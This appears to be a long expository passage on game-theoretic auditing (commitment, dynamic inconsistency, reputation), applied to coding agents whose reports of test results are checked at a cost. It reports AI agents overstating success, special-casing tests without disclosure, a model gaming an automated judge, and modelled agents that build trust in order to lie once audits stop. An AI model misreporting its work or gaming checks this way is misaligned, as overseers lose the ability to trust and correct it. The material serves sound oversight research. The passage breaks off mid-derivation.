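# Commitment and dynamic inconsistency in repeated auditing of a learned agent's reports

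## A verifier, an agent's reports and costly audits

In repeated auditing, one party (the verifier) receives a series of reports from another (the agent) and can pay each time for an audit, which finds out whether the report is true. Examples include a tax office auditing a taxpayer and an arms inspector checking a state that has signed a treaty. Game theorists and economists have studied such cases since the 1960s, with much of their interest in a problem of timing. The verifier wants the agent to expect audits for as long as the two deal with each other, because that expectation helps keep the reports truthful. But audits cost money, and after a run of true reports, another audit seems wasteful. An agent that foresees this may report truthfully only until audits become less frequent.

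AI developers and their customers now face this problem with language models that work alone for long stretches and then describe what they did.

### A coding agent and its test results

Suppose a company gives programming tasks to a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. After each task, the agent reports whether the project's tests passed. The company can accept the report or re-run the tests, which takes computing time and often an engineer's time. Ghosh (2026) observes in *Truthgate* that a task is usually considered finished when the agent says it is, and builds a system that checks independently. After the agent's sealed-off workspace shuts down, the host machine copies out the files and runs the tests on the copy, which the agent cannot change.

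The check is worth having because the reports are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or that went beyond the agent's own records. They also collected 339 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user's challenge; 69.3% of these overstated how well the task had gone. In one case an agent reported that it had fixed a database's start-up, but its new routine discarded every database command. The user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Sorting out a challenged claim took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, which gives a rough idea of the effort a false report requires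 when someone notices it.

The 37% includes honest mistakes and claims that went beyond the evidence, so it is not a rate of lying. Narrower counts are much lower. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent configurations in small repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like finished work. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but two products did so twice. A company that takes on a new agent therefore can't be sure whether it will do this.

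The errors do tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, all nine of the builders' unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. This fits a common simplification in the theory, in which the agent is tempted only to report success falsely and a report of failure needs no audit.

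### Who moves when, and what each side sees

Each task is one round of a game, and a round runs as follows:

1. The agent does the task and sees whether the tests passed. The verifier does not.
2. The agent reports "passed" or "failed".
3. The verifier sees the report, remembers what earlier audits found, and either accepts the report or pays for an audit.
4. An audit reveals the true result. Without one, the verifier learns nothing more about that task.
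5. The consequences follow for both sides, the verifier revises its opinion of the agent, and the next task begins.

The basic model treats audits as perfect, although in practice re-run tests may themselves be faulty. It also leaves out the possibility that an unaudited bug surfaces weeks later. Finally, it assumes that the agent knows the truth when it reports, so that any false report is dishonest. That assumption is doubtful in the database case.

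In practice, step 2 also depends on someone asking for the report. Ghosh gave three Claude models tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, and in 55 runs a model passed by adding a special case for the offending test. When Ghosh then asked for a final report, the model disclosed the special case in all 55 runs. Without the request, two of the models mentioned it in none of their 52 cases.

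### What a learned agent stands to gain or lose

The agent is learned, meaning that training produced its way of reporting and that outsiders can judge it only from its outputs and from audits. The agent's gain from a false "passed" is any result of the report being accepted that favors more reports of that kind, such as a higher reward in training or continued use of the model afterwards. The penalty is any result of the false report being exposed, such as a lower reward, retraining or withdrawal from use.

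Developers can create such a gain unintentionally. Yang and colleagues point out that current reward signals may favor completed work and responses that sound complete, while faithful reporting is harder to measure. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the software environments agents work in. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to its simulated outputs, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making its predictions more accurate.

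None of this requires a conscious motive. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a system need only behave as if it reasoned strategically, however that comes about. Some of their examples involve no reasoning at all. Certain weeds evolved to resemble crops because farmers pulled up those that did not. A simulated robot hand, rewarded when human judges thought it had grasped an object, learned to look as though it had. When researchers screened digital organisms for fast replication during particular test episodes, the organisms evolved to replicate fast only outside those episodes.

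An incentive still has to reach the agent, which can happen through training on audited outcomes, through developers' choices about which version of a model to keep, or through text the model reads about how its work will be checked. A model with fixed weights, no memory between tasks and no information about audits will produce the same reports at any audit rate. Any strategic response to audits in such a model was formed earlier, during training and selection.

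### Why inspecting the model does not replace audits

A verifier who could look inside a model and see whether a report was sincere would have less need to pay for audits. Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, has made progress toward this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to turn a model's internal activity into a text description and a second to reconstruct the activity from the text. The descriptions were informative, and during a check of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without writing so. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

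Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity still need work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from seeking a full account of neural networks toward safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey lists improving and evaluating these tools among the urgent tasks, because of a worry that the older method, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey notes, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Testing in advance cannot make up for these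 weaknesses, because nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges.

Kovařík and colleagues add that inspecting a system's internals is another test, and that a capable system might adapt to it, though they allow that it may be harder to game than an ordinary benchmark. Better tools could reduce that worry, but the verifier would still need to re-run the tests, because a sincere report can be false. The agent in the database case may have had no idea that its repair did nothing.

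### Commitment and dynamic inconsistency

The verifier therefore has to rely on audits, and the agent's conduct depends partly on which audits it expects. Kydland and Prescott (1977) worked out the general form of this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. If people knew the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build and the government protects them.

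Suppose the houses are worth 4 to their owners, levees cost the public 6, and a flood would do 10 of damage to unprotected houses. Once the houses are built, the government builds the levees, because 6 is less than 10. The owners foresaw this and gain 4, so society as a whole loses 2. If the government had been able to rule out levees for good, prospective owners would have faced a net loss of 6 (4 minus 10) and not built there, and nobody would have lost anything.

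Kydland and Prescott put the same point in a two-period model. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be people's decisions in the two periods, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ the government's policies, and $S$ the social objective that the government wants to make as large as possible. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Their second is $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A government that chooses $\pi_2$ when the second period arrives takes $x_1$ as settled and solves

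$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A government that chooses the whole plan at the start has one more term on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

A plan made today takes into account the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. Once today is over, that effect drops out of the calculation, so unless it was zero, the best choice for tomorrow is no longer the one in the plan.

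A plan is dynamically inconsistent when it is best at the time it is made but the planner no longer prefers it when the time comes to act. Commitment is the ability to fix the later action now and carry it out regardless. For a verifier, that means fixing future audits and paying for them even when they no longer look worthwhile. Without commitment, the verifier is tempted to skip the spending it planned, unlike the government in the flood plain example, which cannot refrain from spending.

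Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker weighs the entire future correctly at every step. Its policy is still dynamically inconsistent because nothing makes the later policymaker count the effect that expectations of its policy had on earlier decisions. A policymaker can also commit to a rule that responds to circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* separates rules that prescribe the same action whatever happens, such as a flat refusal of flood relief, from rules that vary the action with circumstances. Both kinds bind in advance. A committed verifier could therefore audit every tenth report forever, or follow a preset schedule that reacts to what its audits find.

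### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Theorists describe the verifier's uncertainty about the agent by means of types. An agent of the honest type always reports truthfully. An agent of the strategic type does so only when it pays. The verifier cannot see the type, and its current probability that the agent is honest is its trust. (In models where the agent's quality changes over time, trust is the probability that the quality is good.)

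Trust moves according to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write $\mu$ for trust before an audit and $q$ for the probability that a strategic agent's report would have turned out true. After a clean audit, one that finds the report true, trust becomes

$$\mu' = \frac{\mu}{\mu + (1-\mu)\,q}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, one clean audit raises trust to about 0.56. Kovařík and colleagues consider a longer run of tests on a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If misaligned, it writes insecure code on any given task with a fixed probability of 1%. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. They present this as the naive calculation. It assumes a fixed probability of misbehavior, but a strategic agent chooses $q$. If the agent is truthful whenever an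 audit is likely, $q$ is close to 1 and a clean audit barely raises trust.

A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that might arise. A mixed strategy leaves some choices to chance, as when a ticket inspector boards one tram in ten at random. A player who is free to choose will randomize only between options that look equally good at that moment, because otherwise it would always choose the better one. An audit rate strictly between zero and one therefore requires a verifier that either is indifferent between auditing and not auditing or has committed to that rate.

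In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the verifier's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Without commitment, these conditions must hold at every point in the relationship, so a promise to audit in round 50 is credible only if auditing will be the verifier's best choice at that point. With commitment, the verifier announces its plan first and the agent responds to it.

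Players can reach an equilibrium without calculating it. Kydland and Prescott expected policymakers and citizens who did not clearly understand the economy to move gradually toward its equilibrium rules. Training might move a learned agent toward an equilibrium in a similar way, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

Discounting means giving later payoffs less weight. With a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 on the next task counts as 9 now, and the same payoff one task later counts as 8.1. The factor can also represent the chance that the relationship continues, which for an AI model depends partly on whether its developer replaces it. A learned agent's patience depends on its training. If developers score each task separately and nothing carries over, training gives the agent no reason to protect its standing for the next task, and $\delta$ is effectively zero. To build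 trust and exploit it later, an agent needs a longer horizon, which could come from rewards that span many tasks or from a general ability to plan.

### Two origins

The study of inspection as a game grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, considers an inspector with a set number of inspections to use within a fixed period or over a fixed series of events. The events might be tremors under a nuclear test ban, each of which could be an earthquake or a forbidden explosion, and the inspector must decide which to inspect. The survey *Inspection games in arms control* traces later work from nuclear material accounting to the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons.

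Economists came to study costly audits through their work on contracts, and Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) gave this research its name. In Townsend's model, one party has an uncertain income that nobody else can see, and owes another party a payment that depends on it. The first party has a reason to report a bad year, and the second can learn the truth only by paying for a check. Before the income arrives, the two sign a contract that sets the payments and specifies which reports will trigger a check. The contract binds both parties, so the verifier's commitment to carrying out these checks is an assumption of the model.

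## Why a verifier that expects honest reports stops auditing them

Economists still often assume, as Townsend did, that a contract can fix future audits. In *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), for example, the two sides can contract on the probability of an audit. Such a contract is hard to enforce in practice, and Pollrich's *Mediated audits* (2017) gives two reasons. The best audit plans are often random, so an outsider who sees no audit can't easily tell whether the verifier broke the plan or the random draw called for no audit. When an audit does take place, outsiders may be unable to observe how much effort went into it. A single-round game is enough to show what happens when the verifier can't make a binding promise.

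### One round with a strategic agent

Suppose the verifier deals once with an agent that it knows to be strategic. The agent can report truthfully or make a false report, such as "passed" after taking a shortcut. With a false report, the agent gains $g$ if the verifier accepts it and loses $L$ if the verifier audits it. The verifier loses $c$ on every audit, whatever the audit finds. Accepting a false report does harm $h$, which an audit would have prevented.

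| | Verifier audits | Verifier accepts the report |
|---|---|---|
| Report is true | Agent 0, verifier $-c$ | Agent 0, verifier 0 |
| Report is false | Agent $-L$, verifier $-c$ | Agent $g$, verifier $-h$ |

If the verifier audits with probability $a$, a false report brings the agent $(1-a)g - aL$ on average. This is zero when

$$a = \frac{g}{g+L},$$

which is the deterrence rate, the lowest audit rate at which a false report no longer pays. With $g=1$ and $L=4$ it is 20%, because four chances in five of gaining 1 exactly balance one chance in five of losing 4.

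A verifier with commitment announces this rate, or one slightly higher so that the agent strictly prefers honesty, and the agent reports truthfully. If an audit costs 1, the verifier spends an average of 0.2 per round and suffers no harm. Any lower rate would save less on audits than it would lose to false reports. With $h=10$ and an audit rate of 19%, for example, the agent would lie every time, and the verifier would lose an average of 0.19 per round on audits and 8.1 from the false reports it accepted.

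This arrangement can't be sustained without commitment. A verifier that expects only true reports gains nothing from an audit, so it doesn't audit. An agent that foresees this gains 1 by lying. But a verifier that expects a lie every time will audit every time, since the cost of 1 is less than the benefit of 10, and an agent that faces a certain audit tells the truth. One side would therefore do better to change under any fixed pair of behaviors. *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification* (Crescenzi, 2013) describes the same dynamic inconsistency in a contract under which an entrepreneur reports a project's earnings to an investor.

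The equilibrium is therefore mixed. Let $x$ be the probability that the report is false. Accepting the report costs the verifier $xh$ on average and auditing it costs $c$, so the verifier will randomize only if

$$x = \frac{c}{h}.$$

The agent will randomize between honest and false reports only if the verifier audits at rate $g/(g+L)$. In the running example, 10% of reports are false and the verifier audits 20% of all reports.

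The verifier audits at the same rate with and without commitment, but the agent behaves differently. Without commitment, the verifier still loses 0.2 a round to audits, and it loses another 0.8 (0.8 × 0.1 × 10) by accepting 80% of the false reports. Its expected loss is 1, five times the loss with commitment. The agent gains none of the extra 0.8, because its lies earn nothing on average at an audit rate of 20%.

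The verifier has no further reason to audit in a single round, but in a repeated relationship it may audit because it wants to be known for auditing.

### Harsher penalties and cheaper audits

Oddly, in the two formulas the agent's gain and penalty determine how often the verifier audits, and the verifier's cost and harm determine how often the agent lies. The table starts from the running numbers and changes one of them at a time.

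| | Audit rate | False reports without commitment | Loss per round without commitment | Loss per round with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running numbers | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Penalty $L$ rises from 4 to 9 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agent's gain $g$ rises from 1 to 2 | 33% | 10% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Audit cost $c$ falls from 1 to 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Harm $h$ rises from 10 to 20 | 20% | 5% | 1 | 0.2 |

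Suppose the penalty rises to 9 while the verifier still audits 20% of reports. Lying now loses the agent 1 on average, so the agent stops lying. Audits then find nothing, and the verifier cuts them back to 10%, where the agent is again indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The rate of false reports must return to 10%, because at any lower rate the verifier would not audit at all. The harsher penalty halves the spending on audits, but more of the false reports go undetected, and the total loss stays at 1. In this game, only a verifier that can commit to an audit rate benefits from harsher penalties.

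If the cost of an audit falls to 0.5 while 10% of reports are false, an audit prevents 1 unit of harm on average, twice its cost, so the verifier would want to audit every report. The agent then has to lie less, and when only 5% of reports are false, the verifier is again indifferent between auditing and not auditing. For the company with the coding agent, automating the re-runs should therefore reduce false reports, but increasing the agent's penalty should not.

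Commitment matters most when audits are expensive. If an audit cost 20, twice the harm it averts, a verifier without commitment would never audit, the agent would always lie, and the loss would be 10 a round. If the verifier could commit to auditing 20% of reports, it would receive only true ones, at an average cost of 4 a round.

### Tax authorities with and without commitment

Economists worked out much of this theory for income tax. Early models of tax evasion, which built on Gary Becker's economic analysis of crime, described how a taxpayer would respond to a given chance of an audit. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, let the tax authority choose an audit rule and commit to it. They focused on a cutoff rule, under which the authority audits only taxpayers who report income below a threshold. This rule does at least as well as random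 auditing, and with lump-sum taxes and fines it is the cheapest way to obtain truthful reports.

The cutoff rule has the same weakness as the 20% plan in the one-round game. Under this rule, the authority audits only people with no incentive to lie, according to Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a magazine article of March 1986. These audits bring in no extra revenue, but the authority must carry them out to deter people with high incomes from reporting low ones. The article also reports that Kim Border and Joel Sobel looked for the most efficient scheme with commitment. In their solution, the chance of an audit falls as reported income rises, and people found truthful in an audit receive a rebate, so they have a reason to welcome it.

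Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, drop the assumption of commitment. They argue that taxpayers will ignore an announced audit policy because it is typically dynamically inconsistent. They call such announcements "empty threats" and exclude them from the model. The practice of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) at the time partly supported this choice. According to the Caltech article, the IRS chose many audits by applying a secret scoring formula to the returns it had received, so taxpayers had no announced plan to rely on. Its automatic comparison of returns with employers' wage reports was closer to commitment, because everyone knew that a mismatch would lead to an audit.

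In the model, a taxpayer's income is either high or low. Only people with high incomes have a reason to lie, and only reports of low income are worth auditing. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the equilibrium audit rate for these reports is

$$\frac{\text{tax saved by lying}}{\text{tax saved by lying} + \text{fine}},$$

which is the deterrence rate again. The share of low-income reports that are false is

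$$\frac{\text{cost of an audit}}{\text{tax recovered} + \text{fine}}.$$

This is $c/h$, except that the benefit of catching a lie now includes the fine, because the authority collects it. Unlike in the simple game, a harsher fine therefore reduces lying as well as auditing, because the authority gains more from each lie it catches. Suppose a lie saves 4 in tax, the fine is 4 and an audit costs 1. The authority then audits half of the low-income reports, and one in eight is false. If the fine doubles to 8, it audits a third of them, and one in twelve is false. The simple game is probably the better guide for AI developers, since retraining or withdrawing a model costs them money and brings in no fine.

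As before, when audits become more expensive, more people lie and the audit rate for low-income reports does not change. The total number of audits goes up because there are more low-income reports.

Graetz and colleagues also allow for some "habitual compliers", who correspond to the honest type. As long as there are enough strategic taxpayers, the share of habitual compliers does not affect the number of lies in equilibrium. With fewer habitual compliers, more taxpayers are strategic, but each of them lies less often, and the two effects cancel exactly. If strategic taxpayers are so rare that an audit would not pay even if all of them lied, the authority stops auditing, and every strategic taxpayer with a high income lies.

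Reinganum and Wilde studied a tax authority that cannot commit to an audit policy in two further papers, *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984) and *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986). In the 1984 paper, the authority chooses how much effort to put into checking each return, and it puts in less when the reported income is higher, as in Border and Sobel's scheme. Taxpayers still under-report, and those with lower true incomes under-report by more.

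All of this assumes that the authority can run as many audits as it wants. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, limit the share of returns it can audit and find that a binding limit generally leads to total noncompliance. Each additional liar also lowers the others' chance of being audited, because the same number of audits must cover more suspicious returns. In the running example, a company that could re-run the tests for only 15% of reports would fall short of the 20% it needs. The agent would always lie, and the company would lose 8.65 a round (0.15 on audits and 8.5 in harm). The same paper cites a real example from 1979, when the IRS's matching program found 9.4 million cases of under-reporting and the agency investigated 3.6 million of them, even though these investigations brought in on average ten times what they cost.

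### When the contract can change as well

A tax authority has to work with the taxes and fines that the legislature sets, but a firm that hires a supplier can also choose how much to order and what to pay. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a verifier that, like the firm, buys from an agent whose production costs are private information. Khalil finds that the audit probability is higher without commitment than with it, whereas the two probabilities were equal in the one-round game.

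The results differ because a contract can change the agent's gain and penalty, which the one-round game holds fixed. To illustrate with Crescenzi's formulas, suppose a project earns either 2 or 10. An entrepreneur who reports 2 hands over all of it, and one caught lying by an audit forfeits the full 10. If an entrepreneur who admits to earning 10 must pay 6, a lie saves 4 and risks a further 4, so the investor has to audit half of the low reports. If the investor lets the honest entrepreneur keep more by asking for only 4, a lie saves 2 and risks 6, and auditing a quarter of the low reports is enough.

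A verifier with commitment may find it worthwhile to pay the agent for honesty in order to audit less, because its audits never catch anyone and it bears their full cost. A closely related model in Henke's (2016) *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement* helps explain why the calculation is different for a verifier without commitment. In equilibrium, the penalties this verifier collects from liars cover the cost of its audits on average. A higher audit rate therefore costs it nothing extra, and it has no reason to pay for honesty in order to reduce audits. This fits Khalil's finding that the agent earns no profit from its private information when the verifier cannot commit.

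A verifier without commitment does have to worry about noncompliance. Its audits are worthwhile only if the agent sometimes lies, but it wants as few lies as possible. It can reduce the number needed by increasing what an audit recovers from a liar. In a version of Henke's model with production, the largest possible penalty is the payment the agent received. A larger order means a larger payment, so a smaller share of lies is enough to justify auditing. The verifier therefore orders more from an agent that reports high costs than it would if it knew the true costs. Khalil finds the same overproduction and describes the verifier's main trade-off as between efficiency and noncompliance. A similar mechanism explains a surprising result in the tax game of Graetz and colleagues, where a higher tax on high incomes reduces evasion. The higher tax increases the temptation to lie, but it also increases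 what an audit recovers, and the second effect is stronger.

In one of Crescenzi's models, the size of a loan also acts as a commitment device, and a lender that cannot commit lends more than one that can. This works only if the verifier can set the stakes in the contract. In the model with the entrepreneur, the investment comes before the contract, so it cannot serve as a commitment device, and the entrepreneur invests less than under full commitment.

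Commitment is not always an advantage, however. Henke considers a verifier that receives a private hint about the agent before it decides whether to audit, such as an anonymous tip or a feeling that something about a tax return is wrong. Suppose the verifier has committed to audit more often when the hint is bad, and the agent always tells the truth. Every audit is then a pure cost, so the verifier will claim that the hint was good whatever it was. It can get truthful reports from the agent or make use of its hints, but not both. Without commitment, the agent sometimes lies, the verifier acts on its hints because audits then have something to find, and accurate hints mean that very few lies are needed. In Henke's basic model, giving up commitment is better once the probability that the hint is correct reaches

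$$q^* = \frac{F}{2F - c},$$

where $F$ is the fine for lying. With a fine of 10 and an audit cost of 1, this is about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The result requires that nobody else can observe the hint. If it were public, the verifier could commit to a rule based on it and would get the benefit of both.

### Why a designer can no longer assume truthful reports

Without commitment, the designer of a contract also loses the revelation principle, one of the main tools for finding the best contract. The principle applies when the designer can commit to every term. If a complicated contract achieves some outcome with agents that hide or distort what they know, a simpler contract can achieve the same outcome by asking agents for their information and giving them a reason to answer truthfully. The designer only has to promise to treat each agent that answers honestly as the complicated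 contract would have treated it in the end. Economists can then ignore all contracts under which agents lie, which makes the search much easier.

This promise is not credible without commitment. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, explain that a truthful answer reveals what the agent knows, and a designer that cannot commit to ignoring this knowledge will act on it. The agent may then prefer to misreport. In auditing, the verifier acts on its knowledge by no longer checking the agent's reports.

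Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that the principle still holds in part. The designer can limit the search to contracts that ask the agent for its information and make a truthful answer one of the agent's best choices, but the agent may not always choose it. In the one-round game, for example, an audit rate of 20% makes the truth as good for the agent as a lie, and the agent tells the truth 90% of the time. An economist who considered only fully truthful equilibria would miss the game's only equilibrium.

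The verifier stops auditing because it learns too much, so limiting what it learns can help. Pollrich adds a mediator to a model much like Khalil's. The agent reports its costs to the mediator, who then draws a contract at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. The verifier sees the contract but not the report, so it remains uncertain enough for an audit to be worth its cost. In general, this does better than letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts.

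Doval and Skreta extend the idea to relationships that last many rounds, where the designer can commit to its actions in the current round but not in later ones. In their framework, a contract specifies what happens in a round and what the designer will believe about the agent afterwards. The designer can again safely assume truthful reporting, because the agent reports to the mechanism, which passes on only part of the information. The framework adds the constraint that the designer's actions in later rounds must be its best choice at that time, given what it has learned about the agent so far.

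## How clean audits raise trust until auditing stops

The verifier in the one-round game knew that its agent was strategic. If the two played that game ten times, and both knew when it would end, every round would go the way a single round does. Round ten is the last, so both sides would play it as a single game. Nothing done in round nine could then change round ten, and the same reasoning runs back to round one. The company would lose 1 on every task, and it would learn nothing about the agent's type from a clean audit because it already knows the type.

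Kreps and Wilson (1982) observe in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that players often seem to try early on to build a reputation for being "tough" or "benevolent", although some formal models of finite games do not allow for this. They add a small amount of uncertainty about a player's payoffs, which is enough to make a reputation worth having. *The Confidence Game* (2026) draws on this work to model a user who delegates to an AI system but is unsure what type of agent it is.

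The company with the coding agent is uncertain whether the agent is of the honest type. Let $p$ be the company's trust, written as $\mu$ in the first section's formula for Bayes' rule. The other numbers are unchanged: a false report gains the agent 1 if accepted and loses it 4 if caught, an audit costs the company 1, and an accepted false report causes harm of 10.

### The trust threshold and the commitment gap

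As in the tax game, a verifier without commitment stops auditing once strategic agents are so rare that an audit would not pay even if all of them lied. If they all lie, a share $1-p$ of reports is false, and an audit prevents harm of $(1-p)h$ on average. This is less than the cost $c$ when trust passes

$$p = 1 - \frac{c}{h} = 0.9,$$

which is the trust threshold.

A verifier with commitment can stop all lies by auditing at the deterrence rate, at an average cost of $c\,g/(g+L)$, or 0.2. Without any audits it would lose $(1-p)h$. It therefore prefers to keep auditing until trust reaches

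$$p = 1 - \frac{c}{h}\cdot\frac{g}{g+L} = 0.98.$$

The two thresholds differ because the verifier without commitment counts only the lies that an audit would catch, while the committed verifier counts the lies that the prospect of an audit prevents. A one-in-five chance of an audit is enough to prevent all lies, so auditing is worthwhile for the committed verifier even when only 2% of agents are strategic, compared with 10% for the verifier without commitment.

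| Trust | Audit rate without commitment | How often a strategic agent lies | False reports | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 67% | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When trust is between 0.9 and 0.98, the verifier would like to promise audits but will not carry any out once the report has arrived. This is exactly the range in which dynamic inconsistency ends auditing. Above 0.98, even a verifier that could commit would not audit. Below 0.9, commitment is still worth 0.8 a round, but its absence changes the agent's behavior. The verifier audits 20% of reports with or without commitment, because strategic agents lie often enough to make audits worthwhile. More trust does not help the verifier in this region because, as with the habitual compliers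 in the tax game, each strategic agent lies more when there are fewer of them.

The gap is $\frac{c}{h}\cdot\frac{L}{g+L}$. A lower audit cost narrows it. At a cost of 0.5, the thresholds would be 0.95 and 0.99. A harsher penalty widens the gap, because only a verifier that can commit benefits from one. With a penalty of 9, that verifier would audit up to a trust of 0.99, while one that cannot commit would still stop at 0.9.

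*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026) derives the same formula for a grant administrator that advances money to an agency. The threshold is $1-c/b$, where $b$ is the public benefit of a project that the agency carries out. The timing differs because the agency learns whether an inspection program is in place before it decides whether to divert the money. The program helps by making a strategic agency do the work, whereas the company's audit helps by catching a lie. In both cases the verifier spends $c$ to avoid a loss that would occur with probability $1-p$, so the thresholds agree.

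### What a clean audit reveals

Let $x$ be the share of reports, from both types of agent together, that the verifier expects to be false. The formula for trust after a clean audit then simplifies to

$$p' = \frac{p}{1-x}.$$

If an audit finds a lie, the company's trust falls to zero, because an honest agent never lies. If there is no audit, trust doesn't change, because the agent reports "passed" whether it did the work or took a shortcut.

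A clean audit therefore raises trust only to the extent that a lie was possible. Suppose first that the company and the agent both consider only the current round. Below the threshold, 10% of reports are then false, and every clean audit divides trust by 0.9. Starting from 0.5, trust climbs to 0.56, 0.62, 0.69, 0.76, 0.85 and finally 0.94, where auditing stops. These six audits take about 30 rounds because the company audits one report in five. Meanwhile, a strategic agent that has escaped detection lies more often, in 20% of rounds at the start, 65% just before the sixth audit and 100% afterwards.

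If the company instead commits to auditing 20% of reports and this deters every lie, $x$ is zero and $p'$ equals $p$. Trust that starts at 0.85 will still be 0.85 after a thousand clean audits, and the company will have just as much reason to continue auditing. The clean record is evidence that the audits work. A manager who took it as proof of the agent's honesty and cancelled the audits would remove the cause of the good results. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov similarly point out that when an agency always does the work under an inspection program, a clean finding confirms the work on that one project but adds no evidence about the agency's type.

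Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, use the connection between doubt and learning to show how an honest player can earn trust. In their model, a firm announces what it will do in each period, and later customers can see whether it kept its word. Customers who do not act on an announcement must think it fairly likely that the firm will break it. If the firm then keeps its word, trust rises noticeably, so an honest firm can face only a limited number of periods in which customers do not act on its announcement. This result requires customers to be slightly unsure which actions are open to the firm. The six audits in the example follow the same logic. The company audits only while it expects enough lies to justify the cost, and during that time every clean audit raises trust by a fixed proportion.

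An unaudited report can also change trust when honest and strategic agents tend to send different reports. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who either shares the decision maker's aims or always wants to push the decision in one direction. Since the biased adviser recommends that direction more often, the recommendation lowers trust even when it proves correct. By the same reasoning, a report of "failed" would raise trust in a coding agent's honesty, and a report of "passed" would lower it slightly. Morris finds that a well-meaning adviser may then give false advice to protect its reputation, and that if it cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that every report reads "passed" and that the honest type never misreports.

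### A two-round game

Two rounds are enough to show what happens when both sides look ahead. The company starts with a trust of 0.85 and gives the agent two tasks. Neither side discounts the second task. As before, the agent reports without knowing whether an audit will follow, and an audit prevents the harm a lie would cause. If the company catches the agent lying on the first task, it still keeps the agent for the second.

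The solution starts from the last round, which both sides play as a single round, given the trust $p'$ carried over from earlier rounds. If $p'$ is below 0.9, on average the company loses 1 and a strategic agent gains nothing. If $p'$ is above 0.9, the company does not audit, so a strategic agent lies and gains 1, and the company loses $10(1-p')$ on average.

In round one, a strategic agent compares two options. Let $a$ be the audit rate. If the agent lies, it gains 1 when there is no audit and loses 4 when there is one. In either case it gains nothing in round two, since trust will be 0.85 or zero. If it tells the truth, it gains nothing now. But if an audit takes place and lifts trust above 0.9, the agent can lie safely in round two and gain 1. It is indifferent when

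$$(1-a)\cdot 1 - a\cdot 4 = a\cdot 1,$$

which gives $a = 1/6$.

The company also has to be indifferent. If it accepts the report, it expects to lose $10x$ now, and it loses 1 in round two because trust is still 0.85. If it audits, it pays 1 now, and what it loses in round two depends on the finding. With probability $x$ the audit exposes a lie, and the company loses 1 in round two. Otherwise the audit is clean and the company stops auditing, so it suffers harm of 10 if the agent is strategic after all. The probability that the agent is strategic and told the truth in round one is $0.15 - x$. The company is therefore indifferent when

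$$10x + 1 = 1 + x + 10(0.15 - x).$$

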